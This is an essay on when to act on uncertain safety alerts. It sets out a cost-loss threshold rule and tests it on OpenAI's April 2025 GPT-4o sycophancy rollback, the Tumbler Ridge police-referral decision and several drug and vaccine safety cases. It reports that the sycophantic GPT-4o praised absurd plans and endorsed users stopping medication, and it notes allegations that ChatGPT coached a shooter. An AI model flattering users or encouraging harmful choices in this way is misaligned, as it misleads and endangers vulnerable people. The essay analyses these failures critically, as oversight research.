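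The auditor can also sample unevenly. If the second check scores each alert, those just below the cut-off are the most likely to have been discarded by mistake. Suppose 500 of the day's discarded alerts are in this borderline group, and the auditor reads 100 of them and 100 of the remaining 9,400. Each borderline alert in the sample then represents five, and each of the others represents 94. One real alert in the borderline sample would suggest about five in that group. The larger group still needs sampling because when both monitors share a blind spot, the second may give a real alert a very low score.

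Sampling works much better where problems are common. If 3% of the flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed had been correct, a random sample of 100 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one correct flag. If 10% had been correct, the sample would almost certainly have included several. Each environment takes longer to check than a conversation, but a weekly sample of that size would probably have exposed the problem early.

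The people who reread the alerts should start from the original evidence, without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) give a good reason for this in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They showed 12 employees of a security operations center real alarms from their own workplace, and asked whether each one pointed to a real problem and why. The employees were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample is small and comes from one center, but the result suggests that the reason written beside a dismissed alert may be wrong even when the dismissal was right, and that an auditor who checks only whether the reason sounds convincing will learn very little.

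The sample should include both alerts that people dismissed and alerts that software dismissed, and the company should record the results separately because the remedies differ. Software that discards real alerts may need a lower cut-off or a different kind of evidence, while reviewers who discard them may need fewer alerts or more time for each. Whenever the company confirms an incident by some other route, it should also search the dismissed alerts for earlier signs of it, which Target and 3CX would both have found.

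## Deciding whether to act before the cause is known

The person who can restrict or withdraw a product usually receives an urgent alert before anyone knows what went wrong. They don't need to be certain that the problem is real before acting. A short calculation shows how likely it must be, based on the harm of acting on a false alarm and the harm of failing to act on a real problem.

### The threshold rule

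Let p be the probability that the problem is real. Let C be the harm that a measure such as a rollback does to the company and its users, whether or not the problem is real. Let L be the harm that the problem would do during an investigation and that acting now would prevent.

Acting now costs C. Waiting costs L if the problem is real and nothing if it isn't, which averages out at p times L. Acting is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than C, or

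$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model and use it for choices such as whether to salt roads when ice is possible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rollback does 2 units of harm, the suspected fault does 5 units a day if it is real, and an investigation takes four days. L is then 20, and the threshold is 2/20, or 10%. If 2% of the company's updates have a fault like this, a signal that is eight times as likely if the fault is real as if it is not raises the odds from 2:98 to 16:98. That is a probability of 14%, which is above the threshold, so the company should roll back.

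Over 100 alarms like this one, rolling back every time would do 200 units of harm. Waiting every time would do about 280, because about 14 of the alarms would signal real faults and each fault would do 20 units of harm. Most of the rollbacks would be unnecessary, which many people will find hard to accept.

If the investigation takes only one day, L falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 40%, so the company should wait. If it takes less than about ten hours, L is smaller than the cost of the rollback, so no evidence would justify rolling back before the investigation ends.

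A measure with a lower cost has a lower threshold. Changing the system prompt might cost 0.2 over the four days, which gives a threshold of 1%. The company's starting probability of 2% is already above that, so by this calculation it should change the prompt before any signal arrives. Such a result usually means the cost estimate is incomplete. A new instruction can make the model worse at other tasks, as Anthropic's word limits did in April 2026. A prompt change may also remove only part of the harm. If it removes half, L falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 2%.

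The measures also affect one another. Once a prompt change has halved the harm, a rollback can prevent only 10 more, and its threshold doubles to 20%. At 14%, the company would do best to change the prompt and postpone the rollback until it knows more.

The rule slightly favours waiting because it doesn't account for the fact that, if the fault is real, a company that waits will have to roll back later anyway. Acting early therefore adds a rollback only when the alarm is false. Correcting for this changes the threshold to C/(C + L), which lowers it from 10% to 9% for the four-day investigation and from 40% to 29% for the one-day investigation. At 14%, the decisions stay the same.

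### Reports that repeat one another

The probability p depends heavily on how many reports are independent. In the example, one report raised it to 14%. A second report of the same strength, from someone with no connection to the first, would raise it to 57%, and a third to 91%. A responder who treated every social media post as another independent report would be almost certain within minutes.

Now suppose a hundred people repost one screenshot. They saw the screenshot but not the fault, and would have reposted it about as readily if it were forged or showed a one-off mistake. Each repost therefore multiplies the odds by roughly one, so the probability stays near 14% and the hundred reposts count as about one report.

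Many cases fall in between, such as twenty users who read the same article and then went looking for the fault. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent answers a set of n similar ones is worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between any two reports. A hundred reports count as one independent report if ρ is 1, and as about nine if ρ is 0.1. Nobody will know ρ for a set of complaints, but the formula shows that even a weak correlation greatly reduces how much evidence they provide.

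A responder should therefore count separate conversations from separate accounts, and give most weight to those that began before the story spread. If a million people have seen the screenshot and the fault affects one user in ten, many of them should have found their own examples within hours. If the original is still the only example in circulation a day later, p should fall.

Reposts can still be a reason to hurry, because they can raise L. If a screenshot shows how to get dangerous instructions out of a model, more people will try the method each time someone shares the screenshot.

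### When waiting is worth something

The rule compares acting now with finishing the investigation, but there is often time for a quick check. Suppose that in the four-day example, staff can spend half a day running the suspect prompts on the old and new versions. This check confirms 80% of real faults and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. The average costs, including any later rollback, are:

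| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Roll back now | 2.0 |
| Check for half a day, and roll back at once only if the check confirms the fault | 1.3 |
| Finish the four-day investigation first | 3.1 |

The quick check is the best choice, even though the simple rule favored an immediate rollback. If the check finds nothing, p drops to about 3.5%, and staff can leave the product alone while the full investigation continues. If the check confirms the fault, p rises to 57%. The delay is worthwhile only because the result can change the decision. If the company would roll back either way, waiting half a day would add 0.35 of expected harm with no benefit.

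The company also has more reason to wait when it can't undo the measure. It can restore a withdrawn model the next day, but it can't take back a report to the police. The case for waiting is weaker if the harm done in the meantime would be permanent.

Engineers may also want to delay a rollback because new examples of the failure stop arriving once nobody uses the faulty version. This is a weak reason if the company has saved the logs and kept a private copy of that version to test.

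### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced this decision twice with its sycophantic GPT-4o update: before the launch, when it could have delayed, and again a few days later.

The update combined several changes, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal in training, which had limited flattery. Experienced model designers had also talked to the new version in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style.

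OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version liked it, but some testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI weighed both and decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

In this case, the fast, quantitative signal was misleading. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic update was at least as likely to do well in the A/B test as a sound one. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites research in which convincingly written sycophantic answers beat correct ones a meaningful share of the time. The good test result therefore should not have made anyone less suspicious of flattery, but it seems to have outweighed the testers' unease mainly because it was numerical.

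A delay would also have done little harm, since users would have kept a version they already had for a few more weeks. A serious fault could have done far more. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million, and some of them were asking for deeply personal advice. Even a small probability of such a fault would therefore have been enough to justify a delay.

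This is clearer now than it was then. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It has not published how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

Soon after the rollout, users posted alarming replies from ChatGPT. Georgetown Law recounts that it praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. It told another user, who had stopped taking medication and reported hearing radio signals through the walls, that it was proud of them. Under the decision tree described earlier, one complete log of either medication conversation would have been enough to escalate immediately, because stopping medication can cause permanent harm.

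After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday. This order makes sense under the threshold rule. The prompt change was easy, and OpenAI made it to reduce much of the harm quickly. The rollback was slower because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. By Monday OpenAI was sure of the fault, so the rollback was worth the time and risk even after the prompt change.

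OpenAI might have done better to change the prompt on Saturday. This is hard to judge because OpenAI has not published what it knew on each day, but such an easy change would have needed very little evidence to justify it. The prompt may also have been part of the problem. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

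Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch. It promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and might let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI's commitment on qualitative signals corrects the right mistake but is vague. It does not specify how many testers have to object, or how strongly, so the company could dismiss any objections as too slight and launch anyway. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

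### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

An alert can also be about a user. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia, for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, the law firm that now represents the victims. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) also describes a debate among staff.

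According to Newsday, OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company banned the account, but it did not tell the police because it decided that the conversations did not meet that threshold. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. The B.C. government (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

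With GPT-4o, OpenAI could remove the danger by replacing the model. Here most of the danger lay outside the product, and a ban did nothing about it. The plaintiffs dispute this contrast, alleging that GPT-4o itself played a crucial role (Michigan Public, 2026). Media reports in September 2026 also suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). If that is true, the flag in June was also a signal about the model, and OpenAI should have investigated what ChatGPT had been telling her.

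The threshold rule also applies to police referrals. Here p is the probability that the user will attack someone, C is the harm of sending police to a person who would not have attacked anyone, and L is the harm that the police would prevent if the person would have. Suppose a false referral is one ten-thousandth as bad as a mass shooting, and police would stop one attack in ten. The threshold C/L is then 0.0001/0.1, or 0.1%. The uncomfortable result is that the rule would refer people just above this threshold even though about 999 in every 1,000 of them would never have attacked anyone.

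Few people would want police to visit 999 harmless users for that reason. The calculation would also fail in practice, because officers who received thousands of referrals would look at each one less carefully and stop fewer attacks. As referrals rose, L would shrink and the threshold would rise. A company can't work out the right threshold from one terrible case.

Measures short of calling the police do much less harm to an innocent user, so a company can take them on weaker evidence. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, describes several that OpenAI has adopted or announced. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's if it closes the teenager's account over violence.

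OpenAI's test also referred to "imminent" danger. Waiting longer is sensible when a danger is distant, but only if somebody keeps investigating. When OpenAI banned the account, it ended the conversations that had caused the alarm. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after her name became public. OpenAI could have used the eight months between the ban and the shooting to gather evidence, but it apparently gathered none.

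#### Hindsight and privacy

The conversations in June 2025 look like an obvious warning now that everyone knows what happened. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, accepts that a report to the police would have been better in hindsight, but argues that people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it. A fair assessment would require knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming that summer and how many of their owners went on to hurt someone, but OpenAI has not published those numbers.

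If some reviewers wanted to call the police in June, though, they reached that view without the benefit of hindsight. The strength of their case is in dispute. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the plaintiffs allege that the safety team found a credible threat to real people and that the company's public relations side overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations or politics played any part.

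Geist's main worry is privacy. If companies have to report suspicious conversations at a low threshold, they will watch their users more closely, and innocent people may face police investigations. He also says the same duty could extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. According to Edelson's post, OpenAI similarly told the *Globe and Mail* that frequent referrals could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. That harm is real, but modest compared with a credible threat to a school.

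Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, by contrast sees no reason for AI companies to set their own standard, since banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals must report patients they believe to be a serious threat. Her comparison with health professionals is stronger, because they also have to predict violence from what someone tells them in private. But they usually know the patient, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI has only the text.

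#### What changed, and the later figures

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told Canada's AI minister in a February 26 letter that mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases and that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

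OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out the process a few days later. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They refer the most serious cases for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. The threshold is still an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers can now infer that risk from less evidence.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. The number therefore doesn't show whether the new criteria led to more referrals, or how many of the referrals concerned people who posed a danger.

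OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US center for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter as referrals for violence. But US law requires companies to report child abuse material, and reviewers can usually recognize it, while a referral for violence involves predicting what someone will do.

OpenAI says that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it cites a Brazilian case. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he planned to murder his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that investigators received only what he typed, without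 ChatGPT's replies.

His release does not show that the referral was a mistake, since Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes the release to delays in the investigation. It is also too early to call the case a success. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts question how far such messages can serve as evidence and stress the need to read whole conversations. Sending the complete conversation would be an easy improvement, because the model's replies can show whether a user was writing fiction or whether the model was encouraging them.

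OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027, but has not said which figures it will include. The most useful would be how many referrals police judged credible, how many they dismissed, and how many accounts that OpenAI reviewed but did not refer belonged to people who later committed violence. These figures would still be incomplete, because police may stop an attack without knowing it.

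### Objections to the rule

Different kinds of harm are hard to compare, and there is no agreed way to weigh a user's worsening delusions against a day of disruption for millions of others. But the rule requires only a ratio. At a probability of 14%, a responder has to decide whether waiting would do more than about seven times as much harm as the measure, and people can often judge that without putting a number on either.

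The probability is uncertain too. In the example, if the share of updates with such a fault could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, p could be anywhere from 7% to 30%, a range that includes the 10% threshold. On average, a rollback would cost 0.5 more than waiting at the low end of that range, but 3.9 less at the high end. A company that cannot narrow the range should therefore lean towards acting. If p is close to the threshold, a wrong choice matters little because the two options cost nearly the same.

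A more serious objection is that the company choosing the measure bears much of C, while other people suffer most of L. Suppose that in the four-day example the company bears the whole cost of a rollback but only a tenth of the harm, through lost customers and lawsuits. Its own threshold is then 2/2, or 100%, so it would wait even if it were certain of the fault. Its staff could follow the rule honestly and still reach the wrong answer because they counted only the company's share of the harm.

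Lawsuits can make the company pay for some of the harm. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counts 41 lawsuits over the shooting, from families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district. One plaintiff relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn the police, and that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

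If the plaintiffs win, companies may refer too many users to the police, since they could owe heavy damages for a missed attack but nothing for a false referral. A false referral mainly harms the user, who may find police at the door. A legal duty to report should therefore come with some penalty for careless referrals, or at least with published figures on them, as Geist proposes.

Independent decision makers would also help. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who make money from them. Kwon, the executive in charge of strategy, says the investigators and the legal department report to him. Even if his account of the Tumbler Ridge decision is right, outsiders have little reason to rely on a judgment made under someone in that role.

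Thresholds for acting also shift in a crisis. Before a launch, people want to ship the product and find reasons to discount a warning, but after a disaster they may accept many false alarms to prevent another. OpenAI's public statements on violent users have tended to follow bad news. Gizmodo noted that the company's earlier description of its police referrals came amid coverage of violence linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

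The usual remedy is to set thresholds in advance. Before releasing an update, a company could commit in writing to change the prompt if staff confirm one conversation in which the model encourages someone to stop taking medication. It could also commit to roll back the update if three such conversations come from unconnected users, or if flattery doubles in a random sample of answers. The document should name the person who decides and a deputy for weekends.

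Such a document cannot cover a fault that nobody has thought of, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy, so it could not have set a limit on it. A general rule would have helped, such as a week's delay whenever two expert testers object for any reason.

A fixed threshold can also be wrong. OpenAI had its "imminent and credible" test before June 2025 and says it applied the test. Companies therefore need to review their thresholds at set intervals, preferably not right after something has gone wrong, using records of both false alarms and misses. They should publish the date of each change and check old cases against the new standard.

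OpenAI has been unclear about when its looser criteria took effect and whether it will recheck earlier cases. O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria had begun several months before her letter, and so before the shooting. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI was already using the looser criteria in January 2026, a search through its earlier bans could have led it to report Van Rootselaar's account to the police in time. Canada's AI minister has since said that the company will recheck earlier cases, but according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

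## What drug regulators' early and late decisions show

Drug regulators have had to act on weak evidence for decades, and later studies have often shown whether they were right. In two of the five cases below, regulators halted a vaccine early because of a danger that proved real. In a third, a manufacturer withdrew a dangerous painkiller years late. The other two cases are alarms about suicide that later evidence did not support.

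| Product | First signal | Response | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield vaccine | 10 reports, December 1998 to June 1999 | Suspended in July 1999, after 15 reports | Danger confirmed |
| Rofecoxib (Vioxx) | A trial in 2000 with 20 heart attacks against 4 | Label change, then withdrawal in September 2004 | Danger confirmed |
| Varenicline (Chantix) | Press stories and case reports after its approval in 2006 | Advisory in February 2008, boxed warning in 2009 | Danger not confirmed, warning removed in December 2016 |
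| GLP-1 weight-loss drugs | About 150 reports in Europe by July 2023 | Investigation, with no new restriction | Danger not confirmed |
| Janssen COVID-19 vaccine | Six reports by April 2021 | Ten-day pause | Danger confirmed |

### RotaShield

The RotaShield vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, the most common cause of severe diarrhea and vomiting in young children. Before the US licensed it in August 1998, trials had found five cases of intussusception among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 unvaccinated infants. Intussusception is a blockage in which one piece of bowel slides inside another. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but officials put the condition on the label and watched for it.

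By early July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimated how many cases would have occurred anyway. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the normal rate was 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. The expected number in the week after a dose was therefore

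$$1{,}500{,}000\times\frac{1}{52}\times\frac{51}{100{,}000}\approx15$$

Only 11 reports in the system matched this calculation, so at face value they showed no excess. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine and report the case if the infant was vaccinated a few days earlier.

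CDC also had hospital data that did not depend on anyone choosing to report cases. The data came from Minnesota and from Kaiser Permanente, a health care organization in northern California. Three infants in Minnesota and one at Kaiser had fallen ill within a week of a dose, which implied about six times the normal rate in each place. CDC considered both studies too small to establish a difference, but they are more convincing together. At the normal rate, the two places combined should have had about 0.7 such cases, and the chance of four or more is about 1 in 180. This rough calculation ignores differences in age and region.

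The three sources were also not fully independent. Kaiser's three vaccinated patients were probably the same infants as in three of the four Californian reports in the national system. Kaiser's patients became ill 3, 15 and 58 days after vaccination, and the three reports list onset at 3, 14 and 59 days.

On July 16, about seven months after the first report, CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November. It expected more data within months, and in most of the country the rotavirus season was still four to six months away. A halt would therefore do little harm, so under the threshold rule fairly weak evidence was enough to justify it.

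*Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, CDC's later account, describes two studies that confirmed the danger. Infants were 30 to 37 times as likely to develop intussusception, a bowel blockage, three to seven days after a first dose as unvaccinated infants were. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October. By the end of 1999, the reporting system had received reports of 112 cases that began before mid-August. Publicity presumably prompted doctors to report older cases, which in this case made the count more accurate.

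The summer's halt did little harm, but the permanent withdrawal may have done a great deal. The vaccine caused roughly one extra blockage in every 5,000 to 11,000 infants, while rotavirus was killing an estimated 600,000 young children a year worldwide, or about one in every 200 born. Even if every extra blockage had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved lives overall if it prevented more than about 4% of rotavirus deaths. Most of those deaths were in poor countries. The balance was much less favorable in the US, where rotavirus killed 20 to 40 children a year.

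According to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*, RotaShield's withdrawal delayed efforts against rotavirus worldwide, and later vaccines had to go through large safety trials first. *Safety study of live, oral human rotavirus vaccine* reports that the US licensed the two successors in 2006 and 2008. They cause far fewer blockages than RotaShield did, at one or two per 100,000 infants according to *Childhood Intussusception*. RotaShield might have taken years to reach poor countries anyway, so the withdrawal can't fairly be blamed for every rotavirus death in between.

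### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, was an arthritis painkiller designed to cause less stomach bleeding than older ones. The warning came from VIGOR, a randomized trial in 8,076 patients that Merck sponsored and published in 2000. Randomized trials are normally the slow, reliable evidence that people wait for.

About 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The published article counted 17 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that at least two of the authors had known about three more for months before publication. Merck replied that these had happened after a cut-off date set in advance. The omission damaged trust in the trial but hardly changed the result. The risk on rofecoxib was 4.25 times the risk on naproxen with 17 heart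 attacks, and five times with 20.

VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen and had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The trial's published report adopted the second explanation, which favored rofecoxib. Regulators in the US and Europe added a cautionary sentence to the label, and sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on September 30, 2004, after a trial in about 2,600 people found that the drug caused about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as a placebo.

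Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, asked when the drug's danger could have become clear. They put 18 trials in the order in which their data became available and recalculated the combined result as each one was added. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on rofecoxib was 2.3 times as high as in the comparison groups (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). They also combined 11 studies of naproxen, which seemed to cut heart attacks by about 14%. If so, a drug with no effect on heart attacks would show a ratio of about 1.16 (1 divided by 0.86) when compared with naproxen, whereas the ratio in the VIGOR trial was five. Jüni and colleagues concluded that rofecoxib should have come off the market several years earlier.

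Merck called the analysis "not comprehensive or new" and said it left out two important studies, according to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected an accompanying editorial that accused it and Merck of acting out of self-interest. Carné and Cruz replied more substantially in *Ten lessons to be learned from the withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib)* (2005). They thought it unfair to pool the trials after the withdrawal, pointed out that VIGOR still supplied most of the evidence, and argued that nobody could rule out a protective effect of naproxen.

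When Jüni and colleagues looked only at trials comparing rofecoxib with a placebo, the risk ratio was 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 3.12, so the data were consistent with both no added risk and a tripled risk. A Norwegian commentary, *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* (2005), cites the Swedish regulator's view that no controlled data had indicated a difference between rofecoxib and placebo before September 2004.

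A later analysis weakens that defense. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* describes a pooled analysis of 30 trials that compared rofecoxib with a placebo. In data up to December 2000, patients on rofecoxib had 2.18 times the rate of death or of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The figure was 1.35 times with data up to June 2001 and 1.43 times with data up to September 2004. The first estimate was too high, as early estimates often are, but it correctly showed an increased risk. Merck had run all of these trials and was in the best position to pool them.

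The evidence in 2000 justified far more than a sentence on the label, because patients had other painkillers and Merck could have started a large trial to test its own explanation. Whether the evidence also justified a withdrawal is debatable.

Health records could also have revealed rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk early. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used British family doctors' records of 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with that patient's use in earlier periods. This method showed the danger within two years of the drug's launch in Britain. A standard comparison with other patients took three years.

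The researchers knew which harm to look for. Two years after launch was mid-2001, when VIGOR was already public, so the records might have settled the argument about naproxen but would not have raised the first alarm. The researchers also suggest that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million extra events, a figure they reached by applying the excess in Merck's last trial to all 80 million users. That figure is probably too high, because many users will have taken the drug for less time than the patients in that trial.

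Voluntary reports had little chance of revealing this problem. The British patients who fell ill were 74 on average, and doctors rarely suspect a painkiller when someone that age has a heart attack. Intussusception, by contrast, is so unusual that the US system had received only four reports of it after other vaccines in the previous eight years.

### Two alarms about suicide

The US approved varenicline, a pill that helps people stop smoking, in May 2006. Davies and Thomas (2016), in *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline*, trace the alarm about the drug to case reports, reports to the FDA, and anecdotes in the press and online that some patients had become suicidal. The FDA issued a public advisory in February 2008 and added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, in 2009.

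The reports were hard to interpret because quitting smoking can itself lower a person's mood. Nearly half of the people they described also had a history of psychiatric illness, according to *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients*. A randomized trial can address both problems because all its participants are trying to quit and chance decides who gets the drug. One such trial, the 12-week EAGLES study, was published in 2016 and did not show a significant increase in serious psychiatric problems. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December, almost nine years after its advisory.

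Many smokers went without the drug in the meantime. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* found that prescriptions for the drug under Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, fell by 38% in the year after the advisory. Prescriptions nationwide fell by 76% between late 2007 and early 2014. *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients* cites an estimate that this decline led to 17,000 avoidable deaths a year from heart disease and stroke.

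That estimate is uncertain, because some of the decline might have happened without a warning, as interest in a new drug wore off, and some of the smokers will have quit by other means. Even a tenth of that number would be a serious harm from a warning about a danger that the trial did not find.

Removing the warning did not clearly increase varenicline prescriptions. Medicaid prescriptions rose by 26% in the year after EAGLES came out, but they had already been rising, and the change in trend could have been due to chance. *Utilization of varenicline among Kansas Medicaid enrollees* found that prescriptions stopped rising after the removal. Davies and Thomas had argued that patients and doctors would take a boxed warning to mean that the drug caused the harm, whatever its exact wording.

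The second alarm was about GLP-1 drugs, a group of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes Wegovy. In July 2023, after about 150 voluntary reports, the European Medicines Agency began to review whether they caused suicidal thoughts (*GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*). Reuters counted 265 such reports made in the US since 2010 (KSL, *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*). Neither number means much by itself, given how many people take these drugs.

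The FDA began its own investigation that month. In January 2024 it reported that it had found no link but that the trials contained too few cases to be sure. It then pooled 91 trials with 107,910 patients, and compared about 1.16 million new users of GLP-1 drugs with 1.08 million people starting another type of diabetes drug. Neither analysis found an increased risk. On January 13, 2026, the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound.

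The warning had been on these three products since their approval, because some older weight-loss drugs had raised the same concern. This request therefore did not reverse a hasty reaction to the 2023 reports. GLP-1 drugs sold for diabetes never carried the warning. The FDA responded to the new reports by investigating and publishing interim findings, and it did not add a warning.

Some doubt remains, mostly about vulnerable patients, because many of the trials excluded people at high psychiatric risk. *GLP-1 receptor agonists and risk of suicide or suicide attempts* mentions a 2024 study of 162,253 obese patients that did find more depression and suicidal behavior among those taking the drugs. But that study compared users with untreated people, and people who seek weight treatment may already be more distressed. The FDA's comparison with people starting another drug partly avoids this problem,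 though its patients all had diabetes.

The FDA took two and a half years to answer the question about GLP-1 drugs, and far longer for varenicline. The agency was partly lucky, because companies had already run dozens of trials whose results it could combine. Even so, *Beyond efficacy*, a review from September 2026, notes that doctors and the public kept discussing the alarm after the evidence had largely answered it.

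### The Janssen pause and public trust

On April 13, 2021, US authorities recommended pausing use of Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine. Nearly 7 million doses had been given, and six women had developed a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets after vaccination. The pause gave officials time to look for more cases and to tell doctors how to treat them, since a standard treatment for clots could make this condition worse. By April 23, when the pause ended, they had found 15 cases in total. The risk was real, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take a different COVID-19 vaccine.

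The pause stopped a vaccination program while the US had nearly 70,000 new infections a day. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* describes how CDC's advisers used models to compare the hospital admissions and deaths that the vaccine would prevent over six months with the clots it would cause. They recommended resuming vaccination for all adults, with a warning.

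There is no sign that the pause made vaccine hesitancy grow faster, although many people had feared it would also put the public off vaccination in general. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* examined the attitudes of 56,193 unvaccinated people. The share who were hesitant or opposed was rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, and it stopped rising afterwards. The slowdown during the pause could have been chance.

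The earlier rise probably happened mostly because willing people got vaccinated and left the group. The study made comparisons only with that earlier trend, and the number of willing people left in the group was shrinking throughout, so it could have missed a modest effect of the pause.

Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, surveyed people and found gaps in their understanding of the CDC's message. The paper's estimate of the effect on hesitancy is weaker evidence because it relies on hypothetical questions, and people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have thought.

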